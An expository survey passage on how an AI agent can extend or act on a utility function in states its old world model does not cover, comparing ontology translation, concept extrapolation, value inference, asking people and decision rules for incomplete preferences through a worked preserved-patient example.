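Even if the world fixes what "alive" refers to, the person's utility might depend on something else. A thirsty visitor to Twin Earth has no reason to mind that the drink is XYZ, while someone buying a gold ring may care a lot whether it is really gold. If scientists discovered that preserved patients are not alive, their families might still want doctors to revive them. An agent that took its value for the patient from L alone would then get that value wrong, even though it read "alive" correctly.

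## Ways to extend a value, or to act without extending it

An agent may have to decide what to do with a preserved patient before anyone settles whether "alive" applies to that patient. Researchers have proposed several ways to work out a value for an unfamiliar state, and an agent can also try to choose without assigning the state a value. In the examples below, a living patient is again worth 80 and a dead one 0.

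### Finding the best-fitting map

De Blanc's method automatically translates a utility function from an agent's old model to its new one. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action *x*, a matrix *T<sup>x</sup>* gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state.

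The method looks for a translation φ, which turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over old states, and a translation ψ in the other direction. Together they should let either model simulate the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, for example, one translates the current state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the method minimizes

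$$\sum_x\Big[D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi\big)+D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi\big)\Big]+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi\big)$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over states. It measures how badly the distribution on the right predicts results drawn from the one on the left. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal description because the matrices in the printed formula have mismatched sizes.) The value of a new state is the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

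In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. The best translation from ten runs of the search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as hoped.

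Translation works less well in a small version of the preserved-patient example. The old model has two permanent states, alive and dead, and the new model adds "preserved". The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or attempt revival, which works only on preserved patients. It then observes whether the patient responds, which only living patients do. The best translation treats the preserved patient as 32% alive and 68% dead, which gives a value of about 25. It leans towards "dead" because the patient doesn't respond, but gives some weight to "alive" because revival works.

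Now suppose doctors develop a second revival procedure with the same effects. This shouldn't matter, but the formula has a term for each action, so the best translation becomes 76% alive and the value rises to about 61. Even with one procedure, a search that improves the translation in small steps can get stuck at a slightly worse translation, which gives the patient a value of 54.

The method always returns a translation, even when none is adequate, because some translation always has the lowest misfit. The 32% also doesn't measure uncertainty about the patient, whose condition the new model describes completely. A user could reject translations with a large misfit, but de Blanc gives no threshold, and adding actions can increase the misfit.

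A stricter definition makes it possible to show that no translation exists. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), an ontology λ assigns numerical features to every case, and a linear translation from another ontology λ̂ to λ is a linear function Ψ with Ψ ∘ λ̂ = λ. If two cases have the same features under λ̂ but different ones under λ, no such Ψ exists. However, the equation applies only if λ already describes every case, and a person who has never heard of preservation has no such description. De Blanc leaves open the similar problem of extending a utility function that covers only some states.

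### Generating several candidates

Stuart Armstrong and his collaborators respond to model splintering, the breakdown of familiar concepts, by producing several extensions of a concept instead of one. Concept extrapolation means carrying a concept into a new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. A police AI that still defined death as a stopped heart would arrest heart transplant surgeons, and the newer standard of brain death would also have to change if doctors could rebuild brains.

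In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI trained on videos of happy people. The training data fit both "make people happy" (R<sub>1</sub>) and "make videos of happy people" (R<sub>2</sub>). Once the AI has both candidates, it can ask people which one they meant or maximize a conservative mixture such as log R<sub>1</sub> + log R<sub>2</sub>.

| Scores (R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub>) | Plain sum | Sum of natural logs |
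|---|---|---|
| (20, 20) | 40 | 5.99 |
| (100, 1) | 101 | 4.61 |

The plain sum ranks (100, 1) above (20, 20), while the mixture ranks (20, 20) higher because a very low score on either candidate sharply lowers its total. Changing a score's units doesn't affect the mixture's ranking, since it only adds a constant to the log, but changing the zero point can. Adding 5 to every score gives (25, 25) and (105, 6), and the mixture then ranks the second slightly higher. Someone therefore has to define what a score of zero means for each candidate. Armstrong calls the mixture "more a placeholder than a full method" and accepts that it doesn't really work when candidates favor opposite outcomes.

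Suppose one candidate counts the preserved patient as alive, which adds 80 points, and the other counts the patient as dead, which adds none. The hospital's other patients contribute 100 points on both, and preservation takes *c* points away from them. Not preserving then scores (100, 100), and preserving scores (180 − *c*, 100 − *c*). Preserving ranks higher under the mixture if *c* is less than about 32, and under the plain sum if *c* is less than 40. Both methods give an answer in this case, which the bounds in the previous section left open.

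But the limits depend on how we count candidates. The previous section gave three descriptions of the preserved patient, and the patient is dead under two of them. If we count each description as a separate candidate, the mixture's limit falls to about 21 points and the plain sum's to about 27, although nobody has learned anything about the patient.

### Where the candidates come from

Armstrong thinks it is harder to list the right candidate than to choose it from the list. In the interview he describes images in which a 0 stands above another 0, or a 1 above another 1. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any fragment of either digit also distinguishes the two kinds of image. Unlabelled images of a 0 above a 1 show that the top and bottom digits can differ. Images with the left and right halves exchanged would suggest different features. So the AI's experience,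 or its world model, determines which candidates it considers.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a two-stage method of this kind, which needs unlabelled examples from the new setting and a few labels. An AI would likewise need examples of preserved patients, or a model that predicts how they behave, before it could find the different ways to extend "alive" to them.

There are also far too many candidate extensions. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want a low one as soon as the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and past behaviour can't rule this out. Armstrong suggests that arbitrary changes in opposite directions tend to cancel. Filan replies that averaging a value with its exact opposite gives zero, so the person would seem to value nothing. Armstrong then appeals to simplicity and to people's own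 views about how their values should change. Both restrict which extensions are allowed, so concept extrapolation still needs a justification for these restrictions.

If nobody chooses between the candidates, the system's existing tendencies determine the choice. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured those tendencies in nine language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model read up to 40 choices by a user who, for example, always preferred a harmless assistant that wrote formally to a just one that wrote informally. The model then predicted whether the user would choose a harmless assistant that wrote informally or a just one that wrote formally.

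On average, the models followed the value in only 30% of trials. The examples supported the value and the style equally, so following the style wasn't clearly a mistake. But the figure was still only 33% when the prompt told the models to follow the value, and it fell to 25% when they reasoned step by step first.

### The CoinRun experiment

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested concept extrapolation on a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fitted the rewards equally well. In the test, the coin could be anywhere.

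The ACE algorithm explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards and produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A "prudent" agent then maximized the average of the two. In another version, a person chose between two images, each showing success under one candidate, and the agent trained on the chosen candidate.

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
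| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, one human choice | 71.7% |

The standard agent had learned to go right and picked up coins mostly by accident, so it beat random moves by only 3.6 percentage points. ACE beat them by 9.9 points with the average and by 16.2 with the human choice, but the agent with the human choice still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Some of its lead may come from extra training, because unlike the standard agent, it trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to reproduce. The prudent agent used a plain average, so the experiment didn't test the logarithmic mixture.

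More varied training can solve the same problem without any extrapolation. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. This only works if someone knows in advance what to vary, and nobody could have collected records of preserved patients before preservation existed.

### Inferring a value from other values

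De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that values have a structure from which an AI can predict the missing ones. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He didn't learn this from the cousin's behaviour around scorpions. He inferred it from the cousin's likely interest in staying healthy. The argument runs as follows:

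1. People value many things because of what they expect those things to lead to.
2. An AI can learn some of a person's more basic values and beliefs about causes.
3. From these it can calculate how the person would value an outcome that has never occurred.

If *r*(*o*) is the value that an outcome *o* has in itself, his formula for its total value is

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

where the impact on each further outcome *x<sub>i</sub>* is the expected value of *x<sub>i</sub>* or its absence if *o* occurs, minus the same quantity if *o* doesn't occur. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to someone, and a vaccine cuts the risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccine's impact is then −10 − (−30) = 20. For a person who is already immune, it is 0. A system that had learned only that this person likes being vaccinated would miss the difference.

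This approach can value the preserved patient without deciding whether the patient is alive. If preservation gives a 50% chance of revival to a life worth 80, and burial gives none, the impact of preservation is 40, which might be most of what a family cares about.

The calculation still needs a value for *r*, the value of being preserved apart from what follows. If the family also values being alive for its own sake, they have to decide whether preservation counts as being alive, which is the original problem. The argument is strongest when an unfamiliar event threatens familiar things, as with the scorpion or an unprecedented catastrophe.

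The impact also depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. On the family's old model, nobody recovers from this condition, so the chance of revival and the impact are both zero, whereas on the AI's model the impact is 40. De Font-Reaulx raises the same problem about a person who smokes only because they wrongly think it harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke.

When reasons conflict, the formula adds their contributions. Suppose a 50% chance of revival contributes 40, breaking with the patient's religious burial customs contributes −30, and the family's long uncertainty contributes −15. The total is −5, so the family should prefer burial. If the chance of revival is 60%, it contributes 48, the total is 3, and the answer reverses.

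A sum also can't represent how one reason changes the force of another, unless someone lists the combination as a separate outcome. Revival may be good only if the patient wanted it, just as more visits were good only if the patient welcomed them. If one listed outcome causes another, the formula can count the second twice. For example, the value of avoiding flu already includes the value of not missing work.

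Whether an AI can find the links between values is partly an empirical question. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained language models on one value at a time, 49 in all, and measured how training on each value changed a model's adherence to 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these effects (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activations when applying the values predicted them better (0.45), though a perfect symmetric measure would have reached about 0.89. So values in these models are connected in ways that their descriptions don't reveal. These connections reflect the effects of training, though, and may not match people's reasons for their values.

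### Staying where a map holds

An agent that can't value a state can try to avoid it, as the household robot described earlier avoids going outdoors. This makes most sense when a good covered option exists and the uncovered states could be very bad.

In the hospital, the rule leads to poor decisions. A dead patient is in a covered state and a preserved one isn't, so the agent would let every patient die rather than preserve anyone, even when preservation is free.

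The agent may also be unable to stay within the states its value covers. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) reports the economist Amartya Sen's point that people sometimes have to choose even though they haven't fully ranked the options. Suppose the patient is already preserved when the agent takes charge, and doctors can't yet perform the revival. Waiting keeps the patient in a state the value doesn't cover. The quickest way back to a covered state is to destroy the body, which would not be cautious. The agent could instead treat leaving the patient preserved as the safe default, but that is also a judgement about an uncovered state.

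### Asking people

The obvious way to fill in a missing value seems to be to ask the person whose values are at stake. In the CoinRun experiment, one answer was enough because the person already understood both candidates.

A family that has never heard of preserving patients for later revival has to answer questions about it using a world model that lacks the concept, so the AI's wording can influence their answer. "Should we go on storing your mother's body?" suggests that she is dead, while "Should we keep your mother here until doctors can revive her?" suggests that she is alive, though both describe the same patient. The AI can explain the facts first, but it has to decide which facts matter, and that choice can also influence the answer.

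It is also unclear what the family's answer would be evidence of. If Waismann is right about open texture, the family is deciding how to use the word "alive" from now on rather than reporting an existing fact about it, and it matters whether they or the patient should decide. If the externalists are right, the family may be mistaken. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong says that asking is a stopgap for current systems. He suggests generalizing human feedback in an idealized way, which is itself a form of extrapolation.

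Narrower questions may be easier to answer. A family might not know whether a preserved patient is alive but still be sure that preservation is better than death. That judgment sets a lower bound on the value of preservation, which a decision rule can use.

### Decision rules for incomplete preferences

An agent can also keep every permitted extension and choose in a way that takes all of them into account. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares rules for agents that have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The same rules work for a set of permitted utility functions:

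- **Maximin** picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.
- **Maximality** rules out an option if some other single option has a higher expected utility on every permitted extension.
- **E-admissibility** rules out an option unless it has the highest expected utility on at least one permitted extension.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces maximality to work by Aumann in 1962 and names Walley as its advocate. It credits Levi with recommending E-admissibility.

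Suppose a preserved patient is worth *x*, which can be anything from 0 to 80, and a hospital has money for one of the following:

| Option | Value | If *x* = 0 | If *x* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the patient | *x* | 0 | 80 |
| Treat someone else | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Split the money | 10 + *x*/2 | 10 | 50 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects treating someone else. Maximality rules out only the option of doing nothing, which is always worse than treating someone else. E-admissibility also rules out splitting the money, because splitting is never best. It is worse than preserving the patient when *x* is above 20, and worse than treating someone else when *x* is below 40. Neither maximality nor E-admissibility determines which of the remaining options to take.

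Maximin always gives an answer here, but the answer can be odd. In an example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and there are six options to choose from. Maximin picks a sure gain of 2.35, even though that option doesn't have the highest expected gain at any probability in the range.

All three rules depend on which extensions someone admits. If *x* is at least 35, they all choose preservation. Adding one extension with *x* = 0, however implausible, makes maximin switch to treating someone else. Leaving that extension out by mistake makes the choice under every rule look more certain than it should.

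An agent with incomplete preferences can also lose out over a sequence of choices. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe an agent that has no preference between A and either B or B+, a slightly better version of B. Suppose A is treating someone else and B is preservation. The agent may swap A for B, pay ten cents to upgrade to B+, and then swap back to A. It has lost ten cents and can do the same again. They note that such an agent might protect itself by committing to a plan or remembering its earlier choices. It could also pick one permitted extension and always maximize that, but then it would be extending the value.

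Uncertainty leads to a further disagreement. Suppose a coin toss decides between preserving the patient and treating someone else. The hospital can keep the original bet or take a reversed one that adds 1 point to either result:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original bet | preserve (*x*) | treat someone else (30) |
| Reversed bet | treat someone else, plus 1 (31) | preserve, plus 1 (*x* + 1) |

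Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an option if its outcome is not worse than the alternative's in any state of the world. The agent has no preference between the two bets' results however the coin lands, so Competitiveness permits it to keep the original bet. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must take the reversed bet, which offers the same chances of slightly better outcomes.

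Francis and Gustafsson's answer follows directly for an agent with a set of permitted extensions. Whatever *x* is, the original bet's expected value is (*x* + 30)/2 and the reversed bet's is 1 higher. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore both rule out the original bet. An agent that compared results only state by state would miss this, because it would ignore that *x* is the same number whichever way the coin lands.

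Bales and colleagues reject Caspar Hare's prospectism because it conflicts with Competitiveness. Prospectism relies on coherent ways of completing the agent's preferences, and *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) refines it by using the whole set of these completions.

### Comparing the proposals

| Approach | What it needs | Can it abstain? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting map | two complete models and a utility function on the old one | no | a duplicate action changes the value |
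| Concept extrapolation | candidates, plus a person's choice or a mixing rule | yes if it asks, no if it mixes | the right candidate is missing, or one view counts twice |
| Inference from other values | basic values and beliefs about causes | only by refusing when an input is missing | the unfamiliar state matters in itself, or small errors reverse a close sum |
| Staying where a map holds | a reliable detector and an acceptable covered option | yes, about value | it gives up good options, or there is no way to stay inside |
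| Asking people | a description that people understand | yes, if people may decline | the question's wording decides the answer |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | a set of permitted extensions | yes, by leaving several options | they leave too many options, or the set omits the right extension |
| Maximin | a set of permitted extensions | no, except for ties | one extreme extension decides everything |

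The results of one of these approaches can be used as inputs to another. In the hospital example, de Font-Reaulx's formula sets *x*, the value of preservation, at 40 plus the value of being preserved in itself. If the family puts the value of being preserved in itself at −5 or higher, then *x* is at least 35, and all three decision rules lead to preservation. The hospital can then act without settling whether the patient is alive, provided the family accepts the AI's estimate of the chance of revival.
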